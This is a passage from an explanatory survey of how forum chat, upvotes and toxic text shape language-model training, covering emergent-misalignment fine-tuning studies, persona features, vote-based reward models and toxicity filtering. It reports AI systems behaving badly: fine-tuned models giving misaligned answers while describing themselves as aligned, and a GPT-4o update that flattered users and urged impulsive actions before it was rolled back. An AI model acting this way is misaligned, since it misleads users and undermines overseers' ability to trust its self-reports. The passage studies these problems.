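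The judge caused much of the apparent misalignment. When a user wrote that they were bored, the model replied with a profane description of the Svalbard seed vault, and the judge gave the reply 10 out of 100 for alignment. megasilverfist switched to another judge and told it that profanity was acceptable, but some of the bias against profanity remained. Perspective has a similar weakness. A developer who uses such a judge to test a chatbot trained on gamers' chat could mistake a change of style for a change of conduct.

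The experiment is small, covering one 8-billion-parameter model. One person made nearly all the judgements, and relatives checked 10 of them. The control copy also trained on a larger set of answers, because megasilverfist hadn't removed the originals of the rejected rewrites. More importantly for chat logs, the training data contained no insults aimed at the reader. Real game chat contains many, so training on it might change a model's conduct more than this experiment did.

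### How fragile the measurements are

The second judge's prompt opened with the evaluator's worry that the model might be harmful. Many studies of emergent misalignment use this wording. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) criticise it as leading and argue more generally that researchers often draw large conclusions from thin evidence. When they rescored the same set of model answers with different judges and cutoffs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

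The choice of questions matters at least as much. Many studies use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than 10. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the 20% rate for GPT-4o fell to 6% when the original researchers used a broader set of 48 questions.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether merely unusual training data could have the same effect. They repeated two earlier experiments, one using unpopular aesthetic preferences and the other, from Bostock's *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025), using harmless answers about faeces. After fine-tuning on the aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of Llama 3.1 8B's coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.52% after fine-tuning on the answers about faeces.

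One explanation is that fine-tuning on anything unusual partly undoes the model's earlier safety training, without giving it a new persona. Bostock considers another explanation, that even this data might suggest a character who breaks norms, because bringing up faeces at random breaks a social norm. But as Bostock says, that would be a very vague norm. If almost any odd habit counts as evidence of a bad character, the persona account becomes hard to disprove.

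The wearing-away explanation can't account for every result, since Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on secure code in the same way and didn't get similar misalignment. But the results with harmless data suggest a useful baseline. If a chatbot trained on forum jokes gives 5% misaligned answers, the jokes' content may not be the cause, because training on harmless answers about an odd subject can produce a similar rate.

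Gupta and colleagues distinguish evidence of what a model does, how its behaviour affects people, and why it behaves that way. The profanity experiment provides evidence only of what the model does. Steering experiments also test causes, because they change the suspected cause and measure the result. None of the misalignment experiments in this section measured how the answers affected the people who received them. Some critics reply that waiting for strong evidence can delay precautions. Gupta and colleagues agree that evidence of behaviour alone can justify monitoring a model, but not claims about its motives.

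### Human-written documents and synthetic replies

Most datasets that cause emergent misalignment are machine-written, so Vetter and colleagues asked whether text people wrote for each other could cause it too. They took one million web documents from the Common Crawl part of Dolma 3 and measured how strongly each activated the misalignment features of their four models. The top documents included descriptions of villains, accounts of abuse and control, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Many came from blogs and from fan sites about fictional characters.

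For each of three features, the researchers took the 50,000 documents that activated it most, filtered them, and had a language model write a user prompt to which each document could be the reply. They kept the 1,000 pairs that another model scored highest for quality and misalignment. From these they made two datasets:

- In the reformatted version, GPT-4o mini removed leftovers of the web page, such as menus, under instructions to keep the person's content and tone.
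- In the synthetic version, GPT-4o mini used the document only as inspiration for a new prompt and reply.

In both versions, the text appeared in the assistant's turn, and the loss counted only the assistant's tokens. After fine-tuning, the models answered eight questions 30 times each. Another copy of GPT-4o mini scored every answer out of 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

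The results for Gemma 3 27B show the contrast most clearly. The learning rate controls how much the parameters change at each training step, and the last two rows come from the same study's earlier experiments with medical advice:

| Fine-tuning data | Learning rate | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformatted human documents | 0.00001 | 2.50% | 20.00% |
| Reformatted human documents | 0.0001 | 4.58% | 32.08% |
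| Synthetic pairs | 0.00001 | 2.08% | 4.58% |
| Synthetic pairs | 0.0001 | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Good medical advice | 0.0001 | 0.00% | 1.25% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.0001 | 35.00% | 5.42% |

The 4.58% was the highest rate for reformatted human documents in any of the three models. In Llama 3.1 8B, more than half of the answers were incoherent at every setting, and hardly any were misaligned. The researchers also tried the raw documents, each placed after the prompt "Tell me about this". This worked even worse, and the models often produced something like a web page instead of an answer.

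Synthetic pairs had a larger effect, which carried over between models. Gemma 2 9B reached 10.83% after training on pairs made from the documents that had activated Gemma 3's feature, and only 5% of its answers were incoherent. That 10.83% is still less than a third of the rate that bad medical advice produced in Gemma 3.

The high incoherence makes the human documents look a little safer than they were, because an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. Among Gemma 3's coherent answers at the higher learning rate, 6.7% (4.58 out of 67.92) were misaligned after training on the human documents, compared with 11.5% (10.42 out of 90.42) after training on the synthetic pairs. This gap is smaller than the gap across all answers, and at the lower learning rate the two datasets barely differed in misalignment.

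Vetter and colleagues also ran the synthetic method on random documents. Gemma 3 then gave misaligned answers 3.96% of the time at the higher learning rate, compared with 10.42% for the chosen documents. So the subject of the documents mattered, even though the human-written versions didn't reliably make the models misaligned.

### What binding a persona would mean

Vetter and colleagues suggest an explanation for why 1,000 synthetic replies can have a larger effect than 1,000 human-written documents on the same subjects. The model has already learned about many villains in pretraining, so another description of one adds little. But a reply in which the assistant itself acts like a villain indicates what character the assistant has. Fine-tuning would then link an existing persona to the assistant role, and the synthetic replies would only have to indicate which persona.

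Their measurements show that training on documents can affect a persona feature without making the model act out that persona. In a separate test, training on the 1,000 raw documents that most activated a given feature made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, but it didn't reliably make the models give misaligned answers.

The experiment leaves several other explanations open. The synthetic replies differ from the human documents in structure, since a reply answers its prompt and a blog post usually doesn't. They also have a language model's phrasing, which may be easier for another model to learn. GPT-4o mini may also have changed the content by making a document's theme more explicit. To separate structure from phrasing, Vetter and colleagues propose a test with human-written replies on the same subjects.

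Wang and colleagues had already fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written text, including faulty mathematics answers, vulnerable code and general questions and answers. The models gave misaligned answers, but almost always together with incoherent ones. Among model versions with little incoherence, fewer than 1% of the answers were misaligned. The toxic persona feature was hardly active, and faulty data was only slightly worse than good data.

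Some of these answers sounded like forum humour. After training on harmless Python functions written by people, the model advised a user with a trespassing neighbour to put up a sign and, if that failed, to "pee on your lawn every morning" to assert dominance. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect from emergent misalignment, perhaps a general disruption from training on text unlike the model's own. When GPT-4o lightly rewrote four of the human datasets, both incoherence and misalignment fell.

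This need not contradict Vetter and colleagues, whose machine-written replies made misalignment worse. Those replies took up themes such as villainy and domination, while Wang and colleagues' rewrites kept content that was mostly not malicious. Machine phrasing may help a model stay coherent while it learns whatever the replies contain.

### The user's side and the assistant's side

Under the binding interpretation, a community's chat messages might affect a model differently depending on whose words they represent. Suppose a forum user writes "my pc died lol what do i do idiots". If a developer puts this on the user's side, writes a helpful answer and counts only the answer in the loss, the model learns to help someone who is rude. If the message is on the assistant's side instead, the model learns to act like the rude user.

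The moderation-bot experiment by Cima and colleagues fits this idea. Training on ordinary Reddit replies on the assistant's side made the bot's replies toxic more often, but the dataset that paired toxic comments with people's interventions showed no such link. However, the two datasets differed in many other ways. A direct test would train two models on the same messages, placed on the user's side for one model and the assistant's side for the other. No such experiment seems to have been published.

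The reformatted documents caused little coherent misalignment even though they were in the assistant's slot, so a text's position can't be all that matters. A message that actually answers the one before it may have a stronger effect, and chat logs contain many such messages.

A Chinese forum might seem to provide a test of the idea. For *COIG-CQIA*, Liang, Bai and colleagues (2024) collected instruction data from Chinese websites and fine-tuned models on each source separately. One source was Ruozhiba, a forum for absurd questions and logical traps. GPT-4o then scored the models on assistant tasks such as summarising, brainstorming and mathematics:

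| Fine-tuning source | Pairs in the dataset | Qwen2-7B average | Llama 2 13B average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53.7 | 6.9 |
| Ruozhiba (absurd questions) | 240 | 83.5 | 42.7 |
| Zhihu (questions and answers) | 8,837 | 63.7 | 26.5 |
| SegmentFault (programming forum) | 458 | 58.6 | 24.3 |
| Douban (books and the arts) | 3,132 | 47.0 | 22.2 |
| Xiaohongshu (posts about daily life) | 1,508 | 36.9 | 16.3 |
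| WikiHow (instructions) | 1,876 | 30.2 | 18.6 |

Qwen2-7B got its best score after fine-tuning on just 240 pairs from a joke forum, well above the 53.7 it had without fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues suggest that the forum's riddles and wordplay improved the model's reasoning. The score alone may not show that forum jokes make a chatbot a better assistant.

That conclusion depends on who wrote the answers, which the paper's main text doesn't make clear. According to that text, responses across the whole dataset came mainly from people on the web, and reviewers edited prompts and responses. If forum members wrote the Ruozhiba answers, the model was trained to produce their humour, and this did no harm to these scores. But if somebody else wrote careful answers to the forum's questions, the model was trained only to respond to jokes, not to tell them.

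The scores fit somewhat better with the explanation that the answers were carefully written. Qwen2-7B's score for summarising rose from 40.7 to 76.7, even though riddles give little practice in summarising. Clear, complete answers, even to riddles, might have taught the model how an assistant should respond on any subject. This is only an inference from the scores, and it doesn't show who wrote the answers.

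The Ruozhiba model may also have done well partly because it was trained so little that it kept most of its existing abilities. With the batch size and number of passes that Liang and colleagues report, 240 pairs allow only about 10 updates to the model's parameters, compared with about 350 for Zhihu.

Among the other community sources, posts from Xiaohongshu and Douban lowered Qwen2-7B's score, while answers to questions on Zhihu raised it. Answering questions is closer to an assistant's job than posting about daily life. WikiHow produced the lowest score, so low scores aren't specific to social media. None of these scores measures persona, and a model could do well on all the tasks but be unpleasant to talk to.

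### One persona or several

The persona account would be simpler if every kind of bad training data produced the same bad persona. Nadaf looked for such a common cause in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed identical replies after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Because the replies were identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for medicine, finance, sport and code.

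The differences pointed in similar directions for all four. Their average overlap was 0.513 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with less than 0.001 expected by chance. Nadaf then removed these directions (the persona subspace) from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, without any harmful fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

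This is strong evidence that the subspace matters in this model, but removing it also stopped the model from giving bad advice on the training subject, which the training was meant to teach. Nadaf may therefore have removed the model's ability to learn a bad character at all, rather than blocking its spread from one subject to others. The experiment also can't show that pretraining created the subspace, because the model had already been through post-training.

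Nadaf also compared the persona subspace with directions for writing style, such as formal and casual. The overlap was 0.182, far above the chance level of about 0.002, but roughly 82% of the persona subspace lay outside the style directions. Style and persona are thus mostly separate in this model. Training on casual chat might shift the persona slightly through the overlap, but Nadaf didn't test this.

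Other experiments suggest that there is more than one kind of misaligned persona. *megasilverfist's shortform* reports that models trained on profanity and those misaligned by other data form at least two distinct clusters of directions. This is consistent with one persona resembling an unpleasant person and another resembling a cartoon villain.

Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and compared what the models did with how they described themselves. They gave each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled. After training on risky financial, medical or sports advice, the models chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time, which matched their behaviour. After training on insecure code, or on bad legal or security advice, they always chose the aligned description. Yet when asked each question ten times,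 these models gave at least one harmful answer to between 65% and 97% of the questions.

The models also differed in whether they recognised their own harmful answers. When offered one of its own harmful answers and an alternative, the model trained on financial advice picked its own 99% of the time, while the model trained on insecure code did so only 14% of the time. A single malicious character would be expected to behave badly and admit it, or at least lie about it consistently across datasets. Asking a chatbot about its persona is therefore a poor way for developers to test that persona.

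Fine-tuning may also make a model worse at playing any character. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked models to answer a questionnaire about moral values as each of 100 people, ten times per question. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, the share of its answers at the extremes of the scale rose from 19% to 73%. Training on secure code instead raised the share to 48%.

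The models also gave less consistent answers when asked the same question again in the same role. On average across four models, a measure of consistency fell by 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so much of the damage came from fine-tuning itself, even on harmless data. GPT-4o still scored perfectly on a simple instruction-following test, so the drop in consistency wasn't a general breakdown. A hobbyist's bot that plays thirty Discord members could become inconsistent in each role even if the log contains no toxic messages.

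## Likes, upvotes and ratings as training signals

Community logs often record what readers thought of a message as well as the message itself. Reddit keeps a score for every comment, X counts likes and reposts, and ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its replies. Developers use these judgements to choose training text and to teach models which replies people prefer. A vote on a message can therefore affect how a chatbot writes even if the message never enters its training data.

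### Votes as a filter

OpenAI's researchers collected GPT-2's training text from pages linked on Reddit because much of Common Crawl was unintelligible and sorting it by hand would have cost too much. Radford and colleagues kept links with a score of at least 3, which they took as a rough sign that people had found them "interesting, educational, or just funny". This gave them 45 million links before cleaning. *WebText Background*, in the documentation for an open copy of the dataset called OpenWebText2, calls this method "decentralized curation".

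The filter was easy to pass. A new Reddit post starts with a score of 1, so it needed only two more upvotes. A score above 3 made no difference, so the filter treated a page that two people found funny the same as one that thousands found useful.

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used votes on Reddit users' own writing instead. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise good web pages from the words and word pairs they contain. They gave it 100,000 examples of good text from OpenHermes 2.5, a machine-written collection of instructions and answers, and about as many from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. Each ELI5 example joined a question to its top-scoring answer, or to the longer one if two tied. The thread needed at least three comments and the answer a score of at least 5.

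For contrast they used 200,000 random web pages. The classifier then scored a huge pool of pages, and the researchers kept the top 10%. They repeated this with other examples of good text and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on each selection. The core score below covers 22 tasks, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers:

| Examples of good text | Core score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
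| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |

OpenWebText2 consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, so the table compares two ways of using Reddit votes. The classifier trained on upvoted ELI5 explanations did better, but its training data also included OpenHermes. The comparison includes no classifier trained on ELI5 alone, or on ELI5 answers chosen without regard to votes, so the question-and-answer format may have mattered more than the voting.

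The classifier also misjudges some texts. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found that many texts given a 0% probability of being high-quality were well-formed and informative, while many given 100% were noisy or nonsensical scripts. This is partly because the classifier learns to reject whatever resembles random web pages, which include plenty of good writing. Its score measures how much a page resembles an instruction or an explanation.

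Other developers have adopted the same classifier. *GneissWeb* (2025), another large web dataset, combines it with a second classifier, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) still uses it as a baseline. Gaming banter contains few of the phrases people use to explain things, so it will probably score low. Rule-based filters already delete much chat for its punctuation, and a filter built on one subreddit's upvotes may remove much of what is left.

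### Training a reward model on votes

A reward model takes a prompt and a reply and gives the reply a number, its reward. Developers then train the chatbot to write replies that earn higher rewards, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. To learn the rewards, the reward model needs pairs of replies and a record of which one people preferred. If reply a has reward r_a and reply b has reward r_b, the usual formula is

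P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r_a − r_b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% probability, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% probability. Training adjusts the rewards so that the recorded choices become more probable.

Forums contain millions of pairs of comments that can be ranked by upvotes. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) took pairs of Reddit conversations that were identical up to the last comment and labelled the one whose last comment had more upvotes as better. For Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, they scored each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded, and added 1 if the person who asked had accepted it. With this formula, 10 upvotes become 3 points, while 48 and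 50 both become 6, so small differences in upvotes can disappear.

A reply's vote count also depends on how many people saw it, and therefore on when it was posted. Suppose someone asks a forum why their stream is lagging. Within five minutes, somebody posts a joke that 1,000 people see. Three hours later, somebody posts the solution, but only 100 people see it. If 5% of readers upvote the joke and 20% upvote the solution, the joke gets 50 votes and the solution gets 20. The vote counts in the log make the joke look preferred, even though readers were four times as likely to upvote the solution.

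One mislabelled pair would do little harm. But suppose the same thing happens across thousands of threads. Readers who saw both replies would choose the solution 80% of the time, yet the joke wins 70% of the recorded pairs because jokes are quicker to write. The rewards should then differ by

r_solution − r_joke = ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39

but training on the recorded votes gives

r_solution − r_joke = ln(0.3 / 0.7) ≈ −0.85

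The reward model's input doesn't include posting times, so it can only learn to predict the jokes' success from their wording. A chatbot trained on these rewards would learn to joke when somebody needs help. If solutions came first as often as jokes did, timing would reduce the difference in rewards but not reverse it.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about raters whose temporary state affects their judgement. In its example, a shift in preference from 50% to 53% changes the difference in rewards by only about 0.12. But if the shift recurs across a whole class of prompts, it consistently favours one kind of reply, and training can magnify it.

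The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits. To account for timing, it treats a comment as preferred only if it was posted later than the other and still scored higher (*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, 2026). The joke and the solution above would not form a pair, but they would if the solution had reached 60 votes. The rule also discards every thread in which the first answer was the best. Since the preferred comment is always the later one, a reward model may learn to favour whatever is typical of late comments, such as correcting what others have said.

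*VPO* (2024) uses the sizes of the scores in the same dataset, so a win by 60 votes to 50 counts as a weaker preference than a win by 60 to 1. This makes better use of close results but does not correct for timing.

Which community did the voting also matters. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs of replies from each of three sites, then tested how often it picked the right reply from new pairs, where guessing would score 50%. In one test, the right reply was the one users had chosen when comparing chatbots. Another test, RewardBench, covers chat, reasoning and safety.

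| Source of votes | Chatbot users' choices | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 84.4% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 69.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 77.0% |

Reddit votes were hardly better than guessing at predicting which reply a chatbot user would choose. This may be because people upvote a comment for being funny or for taking their side, neither of which makes it a good answer. Votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone predicted users' choices with 62.9% accuracy, as well as votes from the whole network did, so the useful part of the signal can't depend much on the subject.

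Wang, Lin and colleagues then trained reward models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. With more data, the models got better at spotting factual errors and irrelevant answers, and the larger ones also improved on questions with a definite answer. The models did not steadily improve at predicting people's subjective preferences. The researchers suggest this is because the models became more neutral about style, while some of the subjective tests favour longer or richer replies.

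People who compare chatbot replies directly tend to prefer structured ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined 2,500 examples from the training data for four reward models. When only one of two replies had a visible structure, such as a list, people chose the structured reply 65.5% of the time. Sometimes the list was probably the better answer, but a reward model can learn to reward lists whether or not they help.

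### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o rollback

Forum readers mostly vote on answers to somebody else's question. ChatGPT users rate replies to their own messages, often about their own plans or writing, which gives flattery an obvious way to earn a good rating. (Users can also rate replies dishonestly on purpose, a greater danger for bots that learn in public.)

Between 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the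 time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI combines several rewards, each with its own weight, and it believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main one, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives honest criticism 0.8 and flattery 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9:

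| Weight of main reward | Weight of users' ratings | Honest criticism | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Both rewards are the same in each row, but with the second set of weights the model learns to flatter.

The ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and OpenAI says only that each change "may have played a part". It published no comparison of the update with and without the new reward. The ratings are a plausible cause because they favour agreeable replies, but that reasoning is not experimental evidence.

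OpenAI's tests before the release missed the model's sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small group of users, people seemed to like it. But those tests also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they partly measured what training had already rewarded. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision and said that concerns about behaviour could in future block a release even when A/B tests look good.

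OpenAI first blamed the episode on too much focus on short-term feedback. Someone who asks whether to quit their job can rate the reply within seconds, long before they know whether the advice was good. OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction but didn't explain how it would measure that.

### Short popular tweets against long ignored ones

Developers can also use likes and reposts to decide which text to leave out of training. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model gets worse after training on posts that hold people's attention without requiring concentration. They started with a million public tweets from 2021 to 2023 and divided them in two ways.

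- By engagement: "junk" tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. Control tweets had more than 100 tokens and no engagement at all.
- By semantic quality: GPT-4o mini labelled tweets as junk if they contained things like clickbait, conspiracy theories or boasting about an ideal life, and as high-quality if they were accurate or thoughtful. Its labels matched those of three human annotators 76% of the time.

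Each dataset contained 1.22 million tokens, because the researchers could not find any more long, ignored tweets. They continued pretraining four models on each dataset and on mixtures with 20%, 50% and 80% junk, going through the text three times. Then they fine-tuned every model on the same 5,000 instructions and answers so it could still follow the tests.

These are the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct with the engagement split. The "before" column shows the model with the instruction fine-tuning but no tweets:

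| Measure | Before | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions with written reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 28.3 | 47.0 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |

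As the share of junk rose, reasoning accuracy fell at every step, from 72.1 to 57.2. This is the study's best evidence, because the amount of text and the training method stayed the same. The other three models also scored lower on reasoning after junk than after control tweets, but by only 3.9 to 6.7 points.

The psychopathy scores are much harder to interpret. Training on only the control tweets, which the researchers had chosen as the harmless alternative, raised the score from 2.2 to 39.7, about half of the total increase. The score fell to 29.4 at 50% junk and rose to 74.1 at 80%, a pattern that a steady effect of junk wouldn't produce. With the semantic split, the score was 25.8 without junk, 9.3 at 80% junk and 46.1 at 100%.

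Nor did the jump appear in the other models:

| Model | Psychopathy before | After control tweets | After junk tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

All four models scored higher for psychopathy after training on junk tweets than after training on control tweets, but in the two larger Qwen models the difference was about a point. Qwen3 4B scored far lower after training on junk tweets than before training on any tweets. The evidence that tweets make models psychopathic therefore rests on one model out of four.

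The scores come from a multiple-choice questionnaire in which the model chooses what to do in invented situations. Xing and colleagues argue, probably rightly, that this is better than asking a model to describe itself. But the study didn't test whether the Llama model treated users callously in conversation. Some misaligned models have described themselves as aligned, so the Llama model's answers may not match its conduct. The junk tweets contained more negative sentiment than the controls, which on the persona account might suggest an unpleasant character, but that difference can't explain why the controls also raised the score.

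### What the tweets changed

The reasoning result also depends on what the junk is compared with. Only 1.3% of the tweets had more than 100 tokens, so the long, ignored tweets used as the control were unusual too. The researchers therefore trained Llama 3 8B on two more sets of the same size, one of ordinary web text and one of random tweets. Reasoning accuracy fell to 66.6 after the web text and 66.8 after the random tweets, compared with 72.1 after the control tweets. The junk lowered accuracy by 14.9 points relative to the control tweets, but by 9.4 points relative to ordinary web text.

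On long texts, the model trained on web text scored 90.3 and the one trained on random tweets scored 76.4. A developer who scraped X without selecting for popularity could therefore still expect much of this damage, which most likely occurs because tweets are short.

Length didn't fully explain the effect. When the researchers split the tweets by popularity alone, reasoning accuracy was 54.1 after training on the popular tweets and 70.7 after training on the ignored ones. The model never received the like counts, so the difference must have come from something in the wording or content of popular tweets, which the study doesn't identify. Repetition is an unlikely cause, since exact duplicates made up 14.1% of the control tweets and only 5.1% of the junk.

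Part of the decline looks like a change of register. The junk-trained model gave no reasoning before 84% of its wrong answers. When the same science questions required only a choice of answer, the gap between the junk-trained and control models was 4.6 points instead of 14.9. The model may have learned to be brief from training on tens of thousands of tweets, none longer than a sentence or two, but the remaining 4.6-point gap suggests that brevity doesn't explain the whole decline.

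These datasets were tiny. Dolma contains about 73,000 times as many tokens from Reddit as each of them contained from Twitter. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of tweets as a small part of pretraining, and Xing and colleagues say that they weren't trying to reproduce such a mixture. Their setup is closer to updating a finished model on a new batch of posts. Even in that case, the learning rate matters. When it was ten times lower, the gap between junk and control on long texts shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3, although the gap on science questions without written reasoning barely changed.

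A larger model, Llama 3 70B, still lost about 5 points on the science questions after training on the junk tweets. But the researchers compared it only with the original model, so training on any tweets might have caused some of that loss.

Xing and colleagues also tried to repair the smaller Llama model. Fine-tuning on 50,000 instructions, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk data, helped more than further pretraining on clean web text. Even after the best repair, the model scored 17.3 points below the original on reasoning and 9 points below it on long texts. They conclude that the damage is deeply internalized.

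That conclusion may be too strong. They deliberately used general-purpose instructions, and examples with worked reasoning might have restored more of the model's reasoning skill, which consists partly of writing out the steps. They also measured recovery against the original model, even though the control-trained model had itself fallen 5.1 points below the original on reasoning. A fairer test would give the control-trained model the same repair and compare the two repaired models.

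## Removing, labelling or keeping toxic text

Xing and colleagues could only partly repair a model after training it on junk tweets, which is one reason to deal with harmful text earlier. Suppose a game forum's log contains the message "uninstall, nobody wants you on this team". A developer has several options:

| Method | What happens to the message |
|---|---|
| Removal | The developer deletes it, or the whole page it appears on |
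| Labelling | It stays, with a note such as "This is a toxic post" in front |
| Steering | It stays unchanged, and the developer suppresses toxicity later, while the model runs |
| Commentary | It stays, and a comment in the voice of the future assistant follows it |

Removal is the oldest and most common of these.

### What filtering costs a model

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch to measure the effects of removing toxic text. They scored every document in C4 for toxicity with Perspective, deleted those above a threshold, and trained a model on the rest. They repeated this with stricter thresholds, and once with an inverse filter that deleted the least toxic documents.

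The last two columns below give percentage changes relative to the unfiltered model, measured after the researchers fine-tuned each model for the task. The openings come from *RealToxicityPrompts*.

| Documents removed | Text left | Toxic output, toxic openings | Toxic output, other openings | Detecting toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.6 | 41.8 | 0 | 0 |
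| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | 81.1 | 40.3 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | 71.3 | 34.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | 65.2 | 30.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | 55.0 | 19.8 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Score below 0.06 (inverse) | 92.2% | 87.8 | 49.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

The strictest filter more than halved toxic output after ordinary prompts. It also made the model worse at answering questions unrelated to toxicity and at recognising toxicity, which is a problem for anyone building a moderation tool.

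Longpre and colleagues note that the poorer answers may come from having less text. That can't be the whole explanation, because the inverse filter also removed text but improved both abilities. However, they trained only one model per filter, so the small differences may be chance.

They also removed whole sources from the Pile. One group, 1.2% of the data, consisted of chat logs from a technical help channel, Hacker News comments, emails and subtitles. Removing it changed toxic output by only 0.4%. Removing books, 6.9% of the data, reduced toxic output by 6.2%, because books contain a lot of swearing and sex. So chat logs aren't necessarily the most toxic part of a training set, although a help channel is probably more polite than game stream chat.

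Filtering for quality can make a model more toxic. When Longpre and colleagues kept only the web pages that most resembled Wikipedia and books, their models became better at most tasks but also produced more toxic text.

### Whose language the filters remove

A filter makes the same mistakes as its classifier, including Perspective's bias against African-American English. Deas, Vente and colleagues (*Data Caricatures*, 2025) searched 12 open training corpora for the dialect, which they call African American Language. It made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in every corpus except one limited to educational pages.

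C4 excludes every page that contained a word on a blocklist. The blocklist cut the dataset by about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million. But it cut the documents that a classifier had identified as African-American English by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604.

That classifier was unreliable. When three native speakers checked samples of the pages it selected, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half, because many were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The true share of African-American English that the list removed may therefore differ from 37%.

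Newer filters use classifiers instead of word lists but have a similar bias. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters that screen for language, toxicity or quality on equal numbers of web texts in African-American English and in White Mainstream English, the variety common on Wikipedia. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African-American English texts.

The blocklist removed some harmful caricatures of the dialect, but the annotators still judged 24.5% of the remaining texts to reinforce stereotypes and 28.9% to be inappropriate for a model to produce. Some writers got past the list by replacing letters with asterisks. The annotators also thought that 51% of the remaining texts with features of the dialect were probably not written by native speakers. Some came from companies' social media accounts.

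*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) measured the effects of several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, such as further training on non-toxic comments or steering its choice of words with a classifier. None of these methods filtered the pretraining data, but all relied on toxicity labels similar to those used for filtering.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so a higher number means worse predictions. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

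Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English. With another method, set to its maximum strength, the ratio rose to almost 400. That setting is extreme, but the gap widened with increasing strength for every method whose strength the researchers varied.

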